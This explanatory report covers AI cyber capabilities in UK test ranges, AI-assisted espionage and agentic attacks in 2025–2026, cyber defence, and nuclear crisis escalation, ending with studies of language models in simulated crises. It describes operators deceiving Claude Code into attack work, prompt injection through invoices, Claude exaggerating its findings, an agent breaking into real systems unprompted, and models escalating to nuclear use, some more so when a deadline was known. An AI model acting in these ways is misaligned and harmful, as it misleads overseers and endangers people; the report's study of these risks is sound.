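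AISI tested a newer version a month later, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC.

| Results published | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
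| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but the December result could not. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, also solved it in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

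Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A well-staffed bank would be a harder target. Still, the limit that testers found in April no longer held by December. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

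AISI has also underestimated how fast AI's cyber abilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and the next models exceeded that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

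### The espionage campaign of 2025

Tests do not show whether real attackers can get the same results. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's account, the operators told the model that it was doing authorised security testing and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people made four to six important decisions per campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets before Anthropic closed the accounts.

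Outside security researchers doubted parts of this story. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would have let others check it or search their own networks for signs of the attackers. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools and failed against most of their targets. A company that sells AI, including for cyber defence, also benefits when people think its models are powerful. Anthropic itself said that Claude exaggerated, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries.

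The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because the few decisions left to people included the most important ones. But the pattern of people choosing the targets and agents doing most of the remaining work became much more credible in the autumn of 2026, when other companies and several governments described similar attacks.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI to carry out an attack, rather than in technical skill. Two-thirds of the accounts were used to write malicious software with AI, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The sample includes only people whom one company caught, so it can't show how common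 such misuse is or how often it works.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For much of 2026, AI's effect was easier to see in software patching than in attacks. In April the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly the same rate as the previous autumn, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts still had not seen exploitation grow to match, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

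Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion. Security testers had built these tools to check their clients' defences. Attackers ran them on cheap open-weight models or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers.

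The best known is ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026. Attackers were using it within weeks. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub came down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but anyone could already have copied it. A count up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

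Two cases illustrate the speed and scale that attackers gained. Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX after compromising ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage computers remotely. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, they gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. A first warning could meet the EU's 24-hour deadline and still arrive long after such an attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, described a campaign by another China-based group against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers planted malicious software at only nine, fewer than one in twenty, but targeting so many at once made even that success rate worthwhile.

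On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure, governments and police forces around the world since at least October. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. "Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI. The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there had been. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, but did not distinguish attempts from break-ins.

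Businesses in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a regulator, which received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September, and two-thirds of the total for fiscal year 2025, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The count leaves out banks and telecommunications companies. The 260 million in the title, twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once because their data leaked repeatedly.

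It is unclear how much of this rise is due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the figures Xinhua reports do not separate these from other attacks. Reports can also increase without more attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports and firms may look harder for intruders when breaches are in the news. Still, a fivefold jump in a few weeks is difficult to explain by better reporting alone, and it came just as other countries were noticing more automated attacks.

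### Faster old methods and new ones

Most of what investigators saw in the autumn was not new. CISA found that AI tools changed the pace of attacks but not the techniques or the weaknesses. The NCSC agreed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked. AI agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little. They also create a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect for now. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

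AI amplifies existing kinds of cyberattack, and the familiar remedies still work, but they have to work more reliably. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection between two systems might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. Agents also combine several minor mistakes into a path to full control. Fixing the flaws with the highest severity scores first can leave such a path open, so the FBI advises starting with the weaknesses that lie on a route to important systems.

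One newer danger is that AI could find so many unknown flaws that keeping software up to date would no longer protect it. Zero Energy suggests that the best models can find unplanned routes through a network, though the autumn's attackers seem to have had little need for this. Companies' own AI tools create another danger, because an attacker can hide instructions in an invoice or email and a tool that reads it may obey them. This kind of attack has no close equivalent in older software. The FBI recommends requiring human approval before any tool that reads outside material makes a payment or changes a record. AI agents have also broken into real systems without an attacker directing them, as OpenAI's did during a security test in July.

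### What defenders have gained

Defenders have had larger visible successes than attackers in finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to large technology companies and groups maintaining widely used software so that they could search their own code first. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one release of its Firefox browser.

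A head start with AI helps defenders in the discovery race. If AI triples their search rate immediately but triples the attackers' rate only three months later, and fixes still take two months, the attackers have about a 38% chance of finding the flaw before it is fixed. Their chance is 63% if both sides get the AI at the same time. But a head start only helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. When Mythos Preview was announced, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

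AI can also speed up the writing of fixes. The US Defense Department's research agency ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and produced fixes for 11. The average task cost about $152. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the discovery of existing flaws shows that the method also works outside a contest.

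By autumn the effect was visible in ordinary software. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, Horne said in November, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

Stopping an intruder who is already inside is harder to automate. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can deploy an AI agent and ignore its mistakes, but a defender needs permission from the people who run each system, and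 a mistake may stop the business.

Suppose a hospital's monitoring software checks 10,000 events a day, of which one is hostile, and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. If the software can disconnect machines by itself, it will interrupt the hospital's work unnecessarily about ten times a day. But if a person has to approve each step, an AI agent that needs three hours for its attack may finish before the response. The FBI recommends a compromise in which software automatically cancels stolen passwords and isolates affected machines, and staff review the decisions afterwards. This makes sense where a mistaken shutdown does little harm, as with an office laptop, but much less sense for a machine that keeps a patient alive.

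### Why hospitals, schools and small agencies benefit late

A large technology company can find a flaw in its own code, write the fix and install it in the same week. Hospitals, schools and small public agencies mostly run software that others wrote, so they have to wait for the supplier's update and then find someone to install it. Many have no full-time security staff. Hospitals also can't easily switch off a scanner that is in use all day, and a manufacturer may have to retest a medical device before anyone changes its software. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames part of the problem on years of underinvestment, warning that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with old weaknesses for AI to uncover.

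The WannaCry worm of May 2017 showed the harm that delays in patching can cause. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service and led them to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office later found that every infected organisation had been running Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for regular support. Microsoft had released a patch for most of the infected machines two months before the attack.

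AI makes such delays more dangerous. In the discovery race, suppose one organisation installs fixes in half a month and another takes three and a half months, so the average is still two months. At the original search rates, attackers have a 37% chance of finding a flaw before the fast organisation installs the fix, and a 53% chance with the slow one. When AI triples both sides' search rates, the chance rises to only 43% for the fast organisation but to 77% for the slow one. Cheaper attempts also make small targets more profitable, which fits Murray and colleagues' estimate that ransomware would grow most against small companies. AISI's test network had no security team guarding it, but many schools don't have one on duty at night either.

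Software that runs on the supplier's own computers can remove much of the delay, because the supplier installs each fix once for all its customers. But those customers depend on the supplier's security. PowerSchool provides software that school districts across North America use to keep student records. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen password to get into its systems and took the data of tens of millions of pupils. The districts could not have fixed the weakness themselves, because it was in PowerSchool's own support system.

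## How crises between states escalate and what has stopped them

A crisis between states is a period when leaders see a threat to something vital, have little time to decide and think war is more likely than usual. Most crises end without war. Since the 1960s governments have tried to prevent war, mainly nuclear war, with hotlines, rules for their armed forces and limits on their weapons.

### Three routes to escalation

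*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, distinguishes between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. In inadvertent escalation, it does what it intended but fails to foresee that its opponent will feel threatened. For example, troops on a routine exercise may seem to be preparing an attack. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody intended, such as a technical fault. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan did not retaliate, but in wartime the same mistake could have looked like an attack.

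Threats of retaliation can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but not from escalating without knowing it. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) recommends clearer communication about red lines to prevent inadvertent escalation, and more reliable equipment and procedures to prevent accidents.

Some scholars think people worry too much about unintended war. The think tank CNAS (2024) argues that few wars have started without leaders' authorisation. But leaders can authorise a war because they have misunderstood what the other side is doing.

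### Why a crisis can feed itself

The security dilemma arises when one state's defences make another less safe. Suppose a country builds missile defences to protect its cities. Its rival, which relied on the threat of striking those cities to deter an attack, responds by building more missiles. The first country sees a growing threat and expands its defences. Each government knows its own motives are defensive and assumes the other side knows this too, so it takes the other's response as proof of hostility.

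Fear of a first strike can turn this rivalry into war. Suppose a government would suffer losses of 100 if its rival struck first, but 80 if it struck first itself, because the rival would retaliate with its surviving weapons. If neither attacks, it loses nothing. Striking first reduces its expected losses only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80%. If a surprise attack could destroy most of the rival's weapons and cut the losses from striking first to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear increases the other's. Submarines that are hard to find keep the threshold high because they can survive an attack and retaliate.

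A commitment problem can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to war. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but no one can hold it to that promise. In 1914 German generals expected the Russian army to outgrow theirs within about three years, and some wanted to fight while Germany could still win.

Misread signals make all of these problems worse. A government may intend a small strike as a sign of restraint, but its opponent may see only an attack. *Back to the Brink*, by the Dutch think tank HCSS, points out that once a crisis has begun, not losing also becomes a goal in itself, even if the original stakes were low.

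McClafferty applies a scheme by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald that sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentive to strike first is and how well leaders can control events.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have little control |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong incentive to strike first** | Staircase: leaders choose each step, and one may be nuclear | Firestorm: fear drives a rapid exchange that no one can stop |
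| **Weak incentive to strike first** | Stability-instability: nuclear war seems remote, so smaller fights seem safe | Brinkmanship: each side uses the shared risk of disaster to make the other back down |

Brinkmanship can work even when a deliberate nuclear attack would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling called it "the threat that leaves something to chance".

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The US military chiefs wanted to bomb them. President John F. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to turn his ships back.

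On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, suggesting that Soviet forces would no longer need to be in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the US embassy in Moscow to the White House, judging by the times recorded on the State Department's copy of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Moscow radio broadcast a tougher message demanding that American missiles also leave Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control of his government.

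On that day, 27 October, both leaders nearly lost control of events. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. US destroyer crews dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the submarine's crew apparently never received the explanation. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

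That evening Kennedy accepted the terms of the first letter and released his reply to the press. His brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* mentions that Robert Kennedy gave him a direct White House telephone number. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal by radio on 28 October, and Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had arrived.

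The Cuban missile crisis ended because Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war and found terms that each could present as a success. Kennedy also chose not to retaliate when an American plane was shot down over Cuba. But neither leader controlled what happened on the Soviet submarine, and Kennedy did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) attributes the outcome to a mixture of "deft handling and dumb luck".

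The slow messages led the two governments to agree on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) was meant to reduce the danger of war by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. The link was a teletype, not the "red telephone" of popular legend, and it sent written messages along a 10,000-mile cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* (2013).

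### The false alarm of September 1983

US-Soviet relations were very poor again in September 1983. Soviet fighters had just shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that a satellite had detected an American missile launch, followed by four more.

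The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new warning system. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later found that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile exhaust.

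Petrov's reasoning depended on how likely he thought an attack was before the alarm. Suppose the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1% of the time. If officers believe the chance is 1 in 100, the same alarm implies about a 91% chance of a real attack. Hostility between states therefore makes the same faulty sensor more dangerous.

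How close the world came to war is disputed. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. Petrov's commanders and the Soviet leadership would also have had to believe a report of an attack. The hotline played no part, but radar that could check the satellite's warning was a safeguard. It was also lucky that the fault produced five apparent missiles instead of hundreds and that a sceptical officer was on duty.

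The absence of nuclear war since then does not prove that the risk was small. If the chance had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 67% chance of getting through 40 years without one.

### What each kind of agreement does

Hotlines let leaders explain an action before the other side misreads it. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate. Two days later, the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Miller (2021) acknowledges that hotlines can carry threats but considers them an inexpensive precaution.

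The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed one another. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at passing ships, and set out signals for dangerous manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to discuss complaints, which kept most of the complaints away from politicians and the press.

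Advance notice of missile tests and military exercises helps states tell routine activity from preparations for an attack. In 1986, 35 states agreed in Stockholm to announce large exercises in Europe 42 days ahead and to allow short-notice inspections. But notice helps only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. In January 1995, Norway told Russia it would launch a scientific rocket. The message never reached the Russian radar crew, and the resulting alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

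Numerical limits address the security dilemma because each side can plan for a known number of weapons instead of the worst it can imagine. New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections ease the commitment problem because they make each side likely to discover cheating before the other gains a decisive advantage.

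### Did the agreements cause the restraint?

Sceptics argue that rivals sign such agreements when they already want better relations, so relations would have improved anyway. The timing partly supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the same friendly summit as the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty that eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet missiles followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman add that arms control is rare because inspections that can expose cheating may also reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

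The best evidence that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did more than reflect friendly relations comes from periods when relations worsened. Serious naval incidents became less common after 1972, even though the Soviet fleet was growing, and the two navies kept consulting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. But the agreement did not settle every dispute. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

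The effect of these agreements remains uncertain because no one can rerun the Cold War without them. Better relations probably make them easier to sign, but agreements that serve both armed forces and reveal few secrets can last after relations worsen. Inspections of nuclear bases seem more fragile. Those under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026).

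### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 tested the crisis tools of two nuclear-armed states that deeply distrusted each other. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it linked to terrorism. It avoided military targets and, by its own account, used a military hotline to say it would stop if Pakistan did not respond. Pakistan then appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

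The next two days showed how both sides can believe they are responding in proportion. India reported overnight drone attacks on 15 places and struck Pakistani air defences in response. Pakistan denied sending any drones, so many Pakistanis saw India's strikes as a second unprovoked attack. Fabricated footage added to the confusion.

Early on 10 May India struck at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, which is only a few kilometres from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could have read the strike as a threat to its ability to retaliate. That morning Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no such meeting was planned.

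The United States at first stayed out of the conflict, which Vice President JD Vance called "none of our business" on 8 May. A day later, after receiving alarming intelligence, Vance phoned India's prime minister to urge talks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief and apparently won Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire. India reportedly insisted that any offer come through the military hotline. Pakistan's director of military operations called at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but his Indian counterpart did not take the call. They spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on the ceasefire at 3:30 p.m.

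Pakistan credits American mediation, while India says that the two countries settled the matter themselves. The sequence of events suggests that both American mediation and the hotline mattered. American officials helped persuade Pakistan to make an offer, and the hotline let India accept it without conceding that an outsider had a role. According to the Stimson Center account, either government could have found a reason to continue, but neither wanted another round. Many of the 30 former officials and experts whom McClafferty interviewed stressed that a hotline works only when political leaders are ready to use it.

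A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities also held, but it does not cover air bases that may house both conventional and nuclear-capable weapons. The two countries notify each other of ballistic missile tests but not of cruise missile tests, as the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* explains. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time in this conflict.

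The BBC's *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds* reports that the border was still shut, trade was suspended and formal diplomacy had almost ceased. The hotline's usefulness therefore did not depend on improving relations. But both governments claimed victory, which may encourage each to take greater risks next time. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to start where this one ended.

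### Where the agreements stand

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. President Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. A week after the expiry, Russia said it would observe the old limits as long as the United States did, according to *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* (Wolf, 2026). Without inspections, neither side can easily check whether the other is complying.

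A replacement would be harder to design because China is expanding its arsenal. If China, Russia and the United States each had 1,550 deployed warheads, each would face 3,100 held by the other two. The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House (2026) doubts that the Cold War treaty model can work among three nuclear peers and finds that nuclear states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. France, for instance, announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal.

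Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries forgo nuclear weapons and the recognised nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament. Its 191 members review it every five years, but the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without consensus. The United States blamed Iran, and Iran condemned American and Israeli attacks on its territory. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the lack of consensus on both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

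Negotiators had already weakened the text in search of a compromise. The final draft put more emphasis on crisis communication and other ways to prevent misunderstandings, but it no longer called for a successor to New START or for human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next review conference is due in 2031.

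## How AI could speed up or slow down escalation

Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets and steer drones, so it can affect a crisis even if no one gives it control of nuclear weapons. It could make escalation more likely in four ways. Leaders may have less time to decide, warning and targeting systems may give bad advice, autonomous systems may cause incidents that look deliberate, and governments may fear that a rival's lead in AI will be decisive. But AI could also improve warning, analysis and communication.

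### Less time to decide

AI can change how quickly armies find targets and act on them, though not the half hour or so that an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target. If one side's software can propose a strike within two minutes of spotting a missile launcher, an opponent that needs twenty minutes may lose its launchers before it can use them. That opponent then has a reason to automate too, or to let junior officers fire without asking permission. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, citing AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

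The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, 2020). The game shows how this can happen, but a single game can't show how often it would.

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. Suppose they have 15 minutes after an alarm, and analysts need ten of them to check it against data from other sensors. If AI does the check in two minutes, leaders gain eight minutes to think or to call the other side. They lose this benefit if the military plans to launch eight minutes earlier because the analysis is faster.

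### What an alarm is worth

When attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system produces many false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 0.1%, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. The chance that an alarm means an attack is:

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 50%

The table covers a million such days, with a real attack on 1,000 of them. The second check is independent of the first and wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. For simplicity, we assume it never dismisses a real attack.

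| Warning system | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false-alarm rate | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% false-alarm rate, with a second check | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.1% false-alarm rate, with a second check | 990 | about 100 | 91% |

A leader who skips the second check to save time faces ten times as many false alarms and detects no more real attacks. With the less accurate system, skipping the check lowers the chance that an alarm is real from 50% to 9%. A government whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little from hurrying.

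AI could reduce false alarms of a nuclear attack by combining data from satellites, radar and other sensors. It might learn, for example, to recognise the reflected sunlight that caused the false alarm of 1983. But developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they have to use simulations and missile tests. A system trained this way may fail in conditions that its designers didn't foresee, and an enemy may try to fool it. Checking one sensor's data against another's is also much less useful if the same AI model interprets both, because it may make the same mistake twice.

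Targeting systems can make similar errors. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after its computer classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. In a crisis between nuclear powers, such a mistake could look like a decision to start a war. But better analysis by AI could also prevent dangerous strikes, for instance by showing planners that an air base like Nur Khan, which India struck in May 2025, is close to a nuclear headquarters.

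### Do people check the machine?

Governments often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will make the final decision. This helps only if the person is willing and able to reject the AI's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed that the prompt was wrong.

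*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how a robot's advice affects decisions about killing. In two experiments, 558 people saw brief images and judged whether each target was an enemy. A robot then gave its own answer, which was in fact random. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, people changed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

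Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with more knowledge relied on it more appropriately. This suggests that training could help people judge when to trust AI. But all three studies tested students or members of the public, and trained officers may behave differently.

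Automation bias weakens the second check in the warning example. Suppose an officer would confirm 10% of false alarms when judging independently, but half the time simply accepts the machine's report. The officer then confirms 55% of false alarms. With the less accurate system, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls from 50% to about 15%. Officers can avoid this by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's, but that takes time.

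### Language models in simulated crises

A chatbot that advises a government could also push it towards using force. To test this, researchers have had language models play the leaders of countries in a crisis.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model each controlled a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. They ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

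All five models escalated at times, often without an obvious trigger, and several built up arms. The researchers scored each action, from minus 2 points for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

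Kenneth Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, twice because the game's accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond what it had chosen and once because Gemini chose it.

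GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all of them. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time. A test without a deadline could therefore have made the model look much safer than it was.

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made similar choices to the experts overall, but could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. Telling a model that all the players on its team were pacifists, or "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference. The models' simulated discussions were also unrealistically harmonious, which is a serious weakness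 in an adviser because cabinets rely on people who object.

There are good reasons not to treat these results as forecasts. Payne's 95% comes from only 21 games, and his players had a menu of nuclear options and an incentive to win. A model may treat such a game as fiction, and no government is known to let a chatbot decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Escalation also depends on the model and its instructions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the design of Rivera and colleagues with two changes that users could make without technical skill, and escalation fell substantially.

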